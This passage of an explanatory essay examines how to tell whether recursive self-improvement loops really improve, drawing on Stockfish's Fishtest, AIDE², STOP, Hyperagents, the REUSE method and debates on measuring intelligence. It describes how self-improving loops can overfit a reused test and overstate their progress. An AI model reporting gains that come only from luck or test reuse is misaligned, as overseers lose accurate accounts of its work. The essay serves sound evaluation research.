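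That test took 321,012 games, played over about two days while Fishtest was also running other tests. The patched version won 82,891 games, lost 81,995 and drew the rest, a gain of about 1 ordinary Elo point. If each game is counted separately, that lead is only about 2.2 standard errors. But Fishtest counts games in pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening twice and swap colours. If an opening strongly favours White, each version tends to win once, and the two results cancel out instead of adding noise. Counted in pairs, the same lead is about 3.4 standard errors, which would take more than twice as many games to reach if they were counted separately.

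One success in about 500 is a much lower rate than the one in 65 for Stockfish 15. Triller accepted that the method was trial and error, but replied that "that's what humans do too, just with a better success ratio". The comparison is rough, since Stockfish had become harder to improve by 2025, and the models of mid-2025 were much worse at programming than today's. Stockfish 18 and 19, both released in 2026, each gained up to about 45 Elo points over the previous version. Their release announcements don't give the number of changes tried or mention any written by language models, so they can't be used to calculate a newer rate to compare with Triller's.

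### How many changes luck alone would accept

Few self-improving agents face a test as demanding as Fishtest's. Many loops accept any candidate that scores higher than the best so far. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) works out what such a loop would do if none of its proposals were better than the starting system.

Suppose every version is equally good, so that the scores differ only by luck. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting system. To be accepted, the second has to beat both earlier scores, which has a 1/3 chance, because any of the three is equally likely to be the highest. The chance for the 99th is 1/100. Over *N* proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

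1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

If every version is equally good, each is tested once, and a proposal is adopted whenever it beats the best score so far, test errors alone will lead to an average of 2.9 adoptions in 25 proposals, 4.2 in 99, and 6.5 in 1,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final version's score after 99 proposals will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting system's, though nothing has improved.

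AIDE²'s main run made 99 proposals and accepted seven. A loop with no real improvements would accept seven or more about 11% of the time, so the count is only slightly surprising. The other two runs accepted two and four. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances, almost exactly what luck alone would produce if all three were equally long. Some proposals in the main run had bugs and received no grade, but this barely changes the comparison, because even with only 80 graded proposals, luck would produce 4.0 acceptances on average.

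The number of acceptances is therefore no evidence that AIDE² improved anything. The size of the increase, from 0.703 to 0.778, is slightly more informative. For luck to explain all of it, chance variation in an agent's grade would need a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Chen and colleagues' result assumes that the error in each score is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution. Real loops break this assumption because candidates usually attempt the same tasks, and tasks that happen to suit the current version will often suit a slightly changed copy too. If all the errors were identical, a loop whose candidates were no better would accept none of them. Lucky acceptances are also rarer if candidates must win by some margin or if some changes make the system worse. The true number for a given loop could therefore be well below the reference figure of 4.2. AIDE²'s errors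 are probably not close to identical, since each grade comes from new runs of the agent, whose results can vary.

A version accepted by luck can also block better ones later. AIDE² doesn't grade the incumbent again when a candidate challenges it, so if the incumbent's grade was partly luck, a better candidate can score lower and lose. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search. Fishtest avoids relying on an old grade because both versions play in every match, which tests the incumbent again against each candidate.

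Repeating the test shows how common lucky scores are. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Chen and colleagues also recommend running the loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, as a control. The apparent gain in that run shows how much gain selection produces by itself.

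Held-out tasks give the clearest answer. A candidate may be accepted because it was lucky on the tasks and runs used to select it, but that luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. If the scoring on those tasks doesn't share the old errors, a loop that made no real improvements has an expected gain of zero. Luck can't plausibly explain all four of the gains that AIDE²'s final agent made over the starting agent. Based on the standard errors that Srikanth and colleagues report, the gain was about 7 standard errors on ALE-Bench, about 3.5 each on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and 2.6 on the weather task.

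These tests cover only the main run. We can't tell whether the runs with two and four acceptances found any real improvements from their grades alone.

### Why a reused test wears out

Tasks remain held out only as long as nobody uses the results to choose what to try next. If a loop has just one fixed test set, every round makes that set slightly less useful as a held-out test.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptances. The first is choosing the best of several candidates, which favours the luckiest one. The second is running many rounds, which gives more chances for a lucky candidate to be accepted. Both would happen even with new test tasks in every round, and statisticians have long had corrections for them. The third is reusing the same test tasks. When the improver sees earlier scores and builds on whatever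 raised them, later candidates become fitted to those tasks, and an ordinary statistical test is no longer valid for them.

In an extreme case, a program that knows nothing about a subject can raise its score on a test using only the total scores from earlier attempts. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the program submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns only how many answers on each sheet were right. It reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. It will now get about 60% on this test but still 50% on any new one.

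Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the damage is often smaller in practice than in the worst case. Improvers usually have a good reason to think a change might help, and they don't try to recover the answers. Fishtest also has less of this problem because it can play new games for every test, while a coding benchmark has a fixed list of tasks.

### REUSE: limiting what the improver learns

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE, which lets a loop reuse one test set while limiting false acceptances. It shows the improver only which candidate it accepted, if any, and hides all the scores. The improver can use separate development data without restriction.

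REUSE compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks and counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to win such a task. REUSE calculates the probability that the candidate would then win at least as many as it did. The smaller this probability, the stronger the evidence that the candidate is better.

How small it has to be depends on what has happened so far. The improver's only information about the test set is the list of past decisions. For any given list, the next candidates would therefore be the same whatever else the test set contained, so an ordinary test is valid for them. Nobody knows in advance which list will occur, so REUSE divides a total error allowance, usually 5%, among all the possible ones. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

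δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here *α* is the total allowance, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds had an acceptance. The powers of *K* account for the choice among candidates in those rounds and in the current one. REUSE uses half of *δ* for the decision and the other half for estimating the minimum size of the improvement. There is then at least a 95% probability that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the kind of task from which the test set was randomly drawn.

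The evidence required to accept a candidate rises steeply over successive rounds. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where the candidate and the incumbent get different results on 50, a single test at the 5% level would accept a candidate that won 32 of those 50. With eight candidates per round, REUSE requires 37 wins in the first round. By the tenth round, after three acceptances, there are 43,008 possible lists of past decisions, and a candidate has to win 47. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of acceptance rules, the required evidence has to rise at a comparable rate, because otherwise an improver that sees only the decisions could eventually get a false improvement accepted.

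### REUSE's measured error rates

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small machine-learning problem, predicting whether a patch of forest belongs to one particular type. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program that learned to make the predictions. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused a set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with 30 runs for each size. The researchers measured the effect of every accepted change on 50,000 other examples that no method had used, and counted the change as false if it had not improved accuracy. The table gives the results for REUSE and five other rules, with gains in percentage points of accuracy.

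| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run (2,000 examples) | False (2,000) | Real gain (2,000) | False (10,000) | Real gain (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the eight | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 17% | 7.19 |
| Same, building on any of the top four versions | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 | 14% | 6.85 |
| Same, choosing parents like the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 18% | 3.89 | 8% | 4.03 |
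| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 | 1% | 7.23 |
| 5% allowance split equally over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 0% | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 0% | 7.19 |

The rules that simply picked the highest score accepted many changes that were not real improvements, and testing on five times as many examples did not eliminate these errors. REUSE made no such errors among the about 270 changes it accepted.

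However, taking the highest score of the eight produced just as good a final system as avoiding false acceptances, because its real improvements outweighed its mistakes. But it overstated its progress by 0.43 percentage points with 2,000 examples, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. REUSE's advantage is that people can trust each accepted change, which matters most when a bad one would be harmful or hard to undo.

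Part of REUSE's success came from using the test set sparingly. Its improver built up a draft on the development data and submitted it for testing only when it looked clearly better on that data. In a follow-up experiment with 2,000 examples, it did so about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tested a candidate on the test set in every round, REUSE still made no false acceptances, but it accepted only one change per run on average with 2,000 examples and about three with 10,000.

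Agent benchmarks are much smaller than that, and each task costs far more to run. For the fourth accepted change in the 500-task example, winning 47 of the 50 tasks on which the two versions' results differ means a measured gain of 8.8 percentage points. A benchmark of that size can confirm a few large improvements, but not a long series of small ones like Stockfish's.

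## Whether the improved version is better at improving

If held-out tasks confirm that every change a loop kept was a real improvement, the system is better at its tasks, but it may be no better at improving itself. An improver that never changes can produce a long series of real gains, as long as useful changes remain for it to find. AIDE²'s main run produced such a series with an unchanged production agent proposing every rewrite.

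A loop like that can be very useful, but it has no built-in reason to speed up, because the last round depends on the same skill as the first. The recursive part of the argument needs evidence about whether the improver gets better at improving.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen and colleagues, who also calculated how many changes would be accepted by chance alone, distinguish five claims people make about self-improving systems. They call a test an audit if its results weren't used to make any choices in the loop.

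| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system outperforms the initial one | An audit on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used in the loop |
| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | An audit of the version kept at each round, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when someone runs it again | Audits of two or more complete runs from the same start, with the spread between them |
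| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage grows over time | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

The first three claims can be true even if the improver never changes, so only the last two are about recursion. Those two don't depend on the first three, because an improver could get better during a run in which the scores stayed flat.

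The standard errors on AIDE²'s held-out results come from running the same final agent several times, so they measure only how reliably that agent performs. To measure how reliably the loop finds agents as good, someone would have to audit the final agents from several complete runs of the loop.

### Why an ordinary run can't identify a better improver

In a recursive loop, the improver and the system it works on change together, which makes it hard to tell whether the improver has become better. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.8. The early improver works on A and the later one works on B, so the later one produces a larger gain on average even though it is no better at improving either system.

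| | Early improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | **0.1** | 0.1 |
| System B | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The run shows only the gains in bold. The two improvers are equally good, but the gains rise from 0.1 to 0.8 because B was easier to improve, which makes the second improver look much better. Comparing rounds that began from equal scores doesn't help, since A and B both score zero.

Real coding agents can score zero for different reasons. One may be unable to program, while another may save its answers in the wrong place and need only a small fix to score well.

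It can also be a mistake to conclude from shrinking gains that the improver isn't getting better, because gains may shrink as the system approaches the highest possible score.

More runs don't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system always determines which improver works on it, the results of any number of runs are consistent with the choice of improver making no difference. Each run only adds data to the same two cells of the table. Real loops involve some chance, so two runs could reach the same system with different improvers, which would give some information about the improvers' effect. But a loop that changes its improver only through the edits it keeps comes close to the case in the proof.

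### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing cells by having both improvers work on identical copies of one system with the same budget. In the example, both would add 0.1 to system A, which would correctly show that the later improver is no better.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about systems such as robots, recommends repeating the comparison from several starting systems, because a result from one may not hold for another. It also recommends checking that the later improver improves the system at all, since it could beat its predecessor merely by doing less damage. Chance affects what an improver finds, so *From Grind to Grasp* compares how much work the two improvers need to succeed with the same reliability.

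A later improver may also do better because it remembers similar problems, without having a better method. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a control for this. If the improver stores its experience in a separate memory, the experimenter can restore an earlier copy of that memory without changing anything else. This is much harder if the experience is stored in the weights, because restoring the old weights changes the rest of the improver too.

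### STOP: a better improver with GPT-4 but not with weaker models

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on STOP, the improver that revises its own code. Its original code prompted a language model for several better versions of a solution and returned the highest-scoring one. The researchers judged each revision of the code by the quality of the solutions it produced.

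The test problem used ten-digit strings of zeros and ones. A hidden rule labelled each string according to whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even, and some of the labels were wrong. A solution had to predict the correct labels for new strings. Every version of the improver started from the same simple solution, so comparing the versions amounts to a swap test.

With GPT-4, the improver's solutions got better over the first three rounds of self-improvement, averaged across five runs. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all of them, but the gains varied widely. The average score rose from 21% to 75% on a problem about satisfying logical formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on one about assigning facilities to locations.

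Performance fell with GPT-3.5, and only three of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Some of its changes, such as randomly replacing text on each line with a small probability, did little harm to short solutions but broke the improver's own, longer code. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless edits to things like prompts and documentation.

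All these models are now very old, so the failures don't show what current models can do. The success is also limited, because the test measured how well the improver revised small programs. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that gets better at this won't necessarily get better at revising itself.

### AIDE²'s ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test on a much more capable system and called it the ignition test. In one arm, the best agent that AIDE² had found in its first 50 steps did the rewriting, and in the other, the human-engineered production agent did. Both arms started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

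The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The evolved agent's average came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other. This may mean it found improvements sooner, but three runs with each agent are too few to tell.

The production agent was a suitable opponent because it had produced the evolved agent. If each generation were much better at improving than the one before, the evolved agent should have won clearly. But both arms also ended close to the 0.778 the main run had reached, so the selection tasks may have left too little room for a better improver to earn a higher final grade. The grades also come from the tasks used for selection, so luck may have raised them.

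A more precise test would need many more runs. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. Each arm would need 32 runs for an advantage of half a standard deviation to equal two standard errors. At the main run's pace, 50 steps take about four days, so 64 runs done one after another would take more than eight months.

### Evolving and frozen improvers in Hyperagents

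A more common experiment is to run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that can't. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test without self-modification was one example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did the same with Hyperagents, in which the meta agent can rewrite itself. On held-out tasks that required predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median score was 0.710 with an evolving meta agent and 0.0 with a frozen one. On designing rewards for simulated robots, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213.

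This shows that letting the improver change was worthwhile over a run of 100 rounds. It doesn't show that the improver from round 100 would beat the one from round 1 if both started with the same system, because the two runs soon had different systems to work on. An early fix in one run could have made every later round easier.

The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so its score didn't measure how well the underlying model could judge papers. In at least three of the five runs with a frozen meta agent, the best agent still scored zero on the test tasks.

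Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came closer to a swap test when they moved evolved hyperagents to olympiad mathematics grading. They tried the original and evolved versions of both the meta agent and the task agent, and kept the meta agent fixed during each run of 50 rounds.

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
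| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare two improvers with the same starting agent and the same number of rounds. The evolved meta agent was clearly the better improver.

The size of the advantage is misleading, though. The original task agent scored zero in mathematics because of the same formatting problem, so an improver could gain a great deal just by fixing it. When the evolved meta agent started from a published grading agent that already worked, 200 rounds raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

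The advantage also faded over longer runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the evolved and the original hyperagents for 200 rounds each and let both keep changing their meta agents. The evolved hyperagents had a median score of 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How often studies test the improver

Chen and colleagues surveyed preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 90 studies that describe their own system in those terms and report an experiment on it. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a system that is better at making improvements.

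Nearly all of the 26 papers offer some support for that claim. Twenty-three report a related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. But only four compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and the same budget. Three more used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched, and seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one. Most of the rest tested something else, such as whether letting the evaluator change helped.

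STOP, one of the four, had mixed results across models. In the other three, the later improver did better. In one of these, *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that changes a model's training data, harness and weights, and can also rewrite its own procedure for proposing those changes. They made two copies of one version of the system. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other.

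The evidence from MASS, another of the four systems, is weaker than it looks. MASS uses one model as its agent, evaluator and optimiser. Chen and colleagues report that it made gains when other models judged its work, but its results were flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

Repeatability gets little attention too. Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) audited two or more complete runs, and 73% reported a single run or didn't say how many there were. One reason is that runs can be expensive, since each may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts. These figures describe missing tests, so they don't show that the improvers failed to improve.

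The survey contains errors. An AI assistant first classified the studies, and a human then classified a random sample of 30 without seeing its answers. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. The assistant had overrated how well studies tested their final systems. After correction, 14% of the studies in this sample that describe their own work as recursive self-improvement audited repeated runs, rather than 22%.

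The count of four is more reliable, because a human checked every study that claimed a better improver. It depends on a strict definition of an identical start, and a looser one would have added a fifth study, in which the later improver brought parts of old solutions with it. Chen and colleagues discuss *Hyperagents* separately from the 90 and also excluded it from the count, because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent. A version of *Hyperagents* dated November 2026, after the survey's cut-off, includes the results for moving each part alone.

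### Whether the improvements carry over to new tasks

An improver is of little use in later rounds if what it learned applies only to the tasks it learned from. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such lessons carry over in six computer games. Of the three methods tested, one keeps a written playbook, another revises the agent's prompt, tools and harness, and the third is Hyperagents. The underlying model stayed fixed. Each method improved one agent per game, making 18 agents in total. The table counts how many of them did better or worse afterwards.

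| Test | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already met | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Another game that needs a similar skill | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The gains usually extended to new tasks in the same game, so the agents hadn't just memorised answers. Learning on one game improved results on another about half the time. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after learning on Hero, but worse on Hero after learning on Sweepmine. The counts include some very small changes, so they are a better guide to whether scores rose or fell than to how much.

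Xu, Yang and colleagues also examined 915 changes the agents had kept. None of them altered the improver, even though Hyperagents was allowed to rewrite its own. The gains in the main experiment therefore came from unchanged improvers.

A further experiment on the game Combat applied Hyperagents' method to an existing harness and explicitly allowed the improver to change itself. The starting harness scored 0.751. The score rose to 1.326 with an evolving improver and 1.207 with a fixed one, so the fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the evolving improver's gain. The comparison covers only one game, and the harnesses in the two runs diverged after the start. In the main experiment, Hyperagents had scored 1.433 on Combat without keeping any change to its improver, though it began from a different harness.

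Results on scientific tasks were less encouraging. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four self-improving systems learn from several sets of research tasks, then tested the 24 resulting versions on 20 new modelling problems. Half of the versions did worse overall than the systems they came from. The average changes ranged from a loss of 3.3% to a gain of 2.6%.

In one failure, a sensible lesson did harm. While learning, Hyperagents had chosen models that looked more accurate than they were, so it stored a rule to pick the simplest of several candidates with nearly equal scores. A later task was to estimate the flow of carbon dioxide in a year with known weather, using data from three earlier years. With so few years to test on, a plain historical average scored about as well as the more complex models. Two of the three runs followed the rule and submitted the average, which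 ignores the weather, and the third blended the average with a model that used the weather. All three scored below every run of the original agent.

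## Whether a fixed test limits how good the system can get

Most of the loops described so far used the same test in every round. Alex Iacob, a PhD student who works on self-improving agents, said that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it" (*The Red Queen hypothesis*, University of Cambridge, July 2026). Iacob's solution is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent.

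People make three different claims about tests and limits:

- A fixed test caps the process, because selection stops once the test can't tell a better version from a worse one.
- No fixed metric caps the process, because people can replace a test that has stopped working.
- Chess has a metric and general ability has none, so a loop that aims at general ability has nothing to climb.

### When a test stops telling versions apart

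A benchmark can stop being useful before any system gets a perfect score. Suppose the incumbent solves 496 of 500 tasks. The best possible candidate solves the remaining four and loses none. If the two were equally good, the candidate would still win all four by luck one time in 16, or about 6%. A loop that accepts a candidate only when luck would produce its result less than 5% of the time could therefore never accept another candidate, however good. REUSE, the stricter rule that Sun and colleagues proposed, would stop accepting candidates sooner. With eight candidates per round, it requires at least 11 wins without a loss even in the first round, so it could accept none once the incumbent failed ten or fewer tasks.

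Opponents can also become too weak to measure improvement. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, it is almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale, because a person would have to play it until they got at least a handful of draws and wins. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1,200 points below an engine scores about one point in 1,000 games. If the engine gained another 50 points, the person would score about 0.75 points in the same number of games. No practical number of games against people would reveal that improvement, but games against other engines would.

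Iacob's claim is therefore right about selection, because once the test can't rank the candidates, nothing in the loop favours the better ones. It is less accurate about ability, because a system chosen for its score on one set of tasks may also get better at others. By the time the test can no longer rank the candidates, the system may already be better than its score shows. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, did much better than the starting agent on a weather-modelling task unlike any used to select it.

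### Solved checkers and drawn chess

The rules of checkers limit how good a program can get. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program could play without ever losing. No later program can do better than draw against it. If Samuel's Alpha and Beta had become that good, they would have drawn every game, and Samuel could not have used the results to choose between them.

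But "perfect" here means only that the program never loses. Several moves may preserve a draw, and some are harder for a fallible opponent to answer, so two perfect programs can differ in how often they beat people. They can also differ in how much computing they need. A perfect program could therefore still be improved in either respect.

Nobody has solved chess. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a program could play it perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. Yet top engines of similar strength now draw close to 100% of their games against each other from the normal starting position or any balanced opening, especially in longer games, according to the Stockfish FAQ. In *HERT book is drawish*, a forum thread about one set of openings, Jouni posted a 200-game match between two versions of Stockfish in which every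 game was a draw. In another member's test, Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of 500 games against itself, while the much older Stockfish 11 drew 71%.

Draws hide differences in strength. The FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which it counts as a convincing win. The winner's score is 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390 points.

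The draws don't prove that the engines play almost perfectly. Nearly perfect players would draw most of their games if the correct result of chess is a draw, as most experts believe, but so would two engines with the same blind spots. When the Go program KataGo played itself, for example, the games did not expose the weakness that its attackers found.

Stockfish's testers responded by changing the starting positions. Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, announced that Fishtest had adopted his collection of openings in which one side already has an advantage. He expected the draw rate to fall from about 90% to about 50%. On Fishtest, two engines play each opening twice, swapping sides. If the advantage is about the right size, the stronger engine may win with the better side and draw with the worse one. If it is too small, both games are drawn, and if it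 is too large, each engine wins once, so neither result shows which engine is stronger.

The new openings could therefore become less useful for testing too. In *UHO Draw Death?* (2022), Kappe warned that the top engines were becoming so strong that pairs of games might increasingly end 1–1. In some games, one side already had a losing position two or three moves after the opening. Kappe expected testers to have to choose openings from an ever narrower range.

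Changing the test also changed which engines it favoured. Pohl quotes a Fishtest contributor who expected the unbalanced openings to favour patches that do well in "sharp" positions, and who could not predict where this different "evolutionary pressure" would lead. According to the forum thread *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, a Stockfish maintainer later called the switch a success but mentioned a case in which the measured gain depended considerably on the choice of openings.

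Stockfish kept improving after games from balanced openings had become a poor way to detect improvements. Stockfish 16 was up to 50 Elo points stronger than version 15 in the project's own tests, and Stockfish 17 was up to 46 points stronger than version 16. Versions 18 and 19 brought gains of about the same size.

### Bounded scores and bounded ability

A score can have a maximum even if the ability it measures doesn't. The philosopher Toby Ord uses reliability as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). A system's reliability can be measured by the percentage of answers it gets right or by how long it goes between failures. The table shows both measures for a system that twice becomes ten times as reliable.

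| Answers right | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

The second improvement is a tenth as large as the first when measured by the percentage of tasks the system completes, which makes the system seem to be running out of room to improve. But each improvement multiplies the number of tasks per failure by ten. A system that never failed would score 100% on the first measure and infinity on the second.

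Neither a maximum score nor an infinite one can show whether the ability itself has a limit. Ord makes this point about infinite scores using the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing.

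### Chiang's and Chollet's objections

In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the writer Ted Chiang made a well-known version of the claim that general ability has no metric. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his view that the more people examine the underlying assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes". A critical reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, summarises two of the assumptions he questions. One is that intelligence is a single quantity, so that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. The other is that there is no limit to how general an intelligence can be.

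The reply to the first point is that hardly any AI researcher thinks one number captures intelligence. Also according to the reply, a 50-point step sounds difficult only because it is large, and 50 one-point steps would have the same effect. The reply to the second point is that there may be a limit, but there is no reason for it to be near human level.

Smaller steps help only if someone can detect them, and IQ tests couldn't detect them at very high scores. IQ ranks people against a population with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, and the usual bell curve predicts about one such person in 10^40. Nobody exists to calibrate the test on at that level, so the difference between 300 and 301 has no agreed meaning. Chiang's objection is serious for a loop that depends on a single score, but it doesn't show that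 people are close to the limit of any ability.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that every known intelligent system is specialised. An octopus is specialised for living as an octopus, for example, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. On this view, nobody can measure intelligence except on a particular problem. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

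Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds where the past doesn't help predict the future. In such a world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is as likely as ever to land tails. The real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more kinds of pattern than others.

He illustrated this with ways to predict coin flips. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 73%. That is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

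(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

With 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about 67%. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule soon does nearly as well as the method with that number built in, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it can't detect a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, which a person notices quickly. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no computer could run, covers every pattern that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with short programs. Each method learns from a wider range of environments than the one before, so "more general" has a meaning in the real world, whatever their average performance over all possible worlds.

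Yudkowsky's answer refutes Chollet's use of the theorem. But Yudkowsky claims only that general ability can be ordered informally, between milestones that are far enough apart. That is enough to rank a person above an octopus, but a copy-modify-evaluate loop has to choose between two versions that may differ by 1%. General ability can be real even though nobody can measure it precisely enough to guide such a loop.

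Another argument in the reply is weaker. Yudkowsky asks why a system couldn't do what AlphaGo Zero did with Go and teach itself to reason better than people. The rules of Go determine who won, but nothing comparable determines whether one way of reasoning is better than another across all subjects.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes Chollet's later proposal to measure a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knows and the experience it gets. A high score at chess or Go measures only one skill, and extra training data can inflate it. Other researchers prefer to measure what a system can do rather than how efficiently it learned to do it. Ord points out that the two approaches can rank the same systems differently.

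### Whether other measures can stand in

A process can increase an ability without measuring it. Natural selection never tested for intelligence, but Hutter notes that intelligence helped people survive and have children for much of human evolution. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, and they became capable at many things that nobody had scored them on. A self-improving loop could therefore raise general ability without measuring it, but only if what it does measure tends to rise with general ability, which is hard to guarantee. Hutter also observes that bacteria survive and multiply very well without being intelligent.

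The obvious choice is to combine many partial tests. Someone then has to decide how much each one counts, because the scores don't determine which weighting is right. Suppose a change raises a model's mathematics score by 6 points and lowers its software engineering score by 3. If the two count equally, the average rises by 1.5 points and the loop keeps the change. If software engineering counts three times as much, the average falls by 0.75 and the loop rejects it.

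A loop could avoid the choice by accepting only changes that lower no score. With noisy tests, this rule would reject almost every change. Suppose a change improves one ability and has no effect on 19 others. If each of those 19 scores is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that none falls is about one in 500,000. The loop would have to ignore small drops, so real losses could build up over many rounds if each was too small to stop a change.

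Partial tests are still useful. If a system improves a lot on nearly every test, including new ones, it has become more capable under almost any weighting. Partial tests are much less useful when the improvements are small and make the system worse at something else.

Another possible measure is skill at AI research. A loop for building better AI doesn't directly need a system that is good at poetry or medicine. Srikanth and colleagues used this measure for AIDE², whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine used coding tasks.

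This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each of AIDE²'s tasks came with a number to improve, such as a model's accuracy or a program's score in an optimisation contest. An agent that gets better at improving such numbers is a better researcher when the right number is known. But an agent trying to build a more generally capable AI still needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded.

Speed and efficiency have a similar limitation. Ord notes that many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track how efficiently AI uses computing power, because that is easier to define than intelligence. These models describe an "efficiency explosion". He doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of systems good at everything, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Performance may level off on tasks without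 such a check.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formally defines an agent's general intelligence as a single number. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this description. The rewards in an environment can never add up to more than 1.

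An intelligent agent should do well in many environments, so the measure covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many of these, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in it. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

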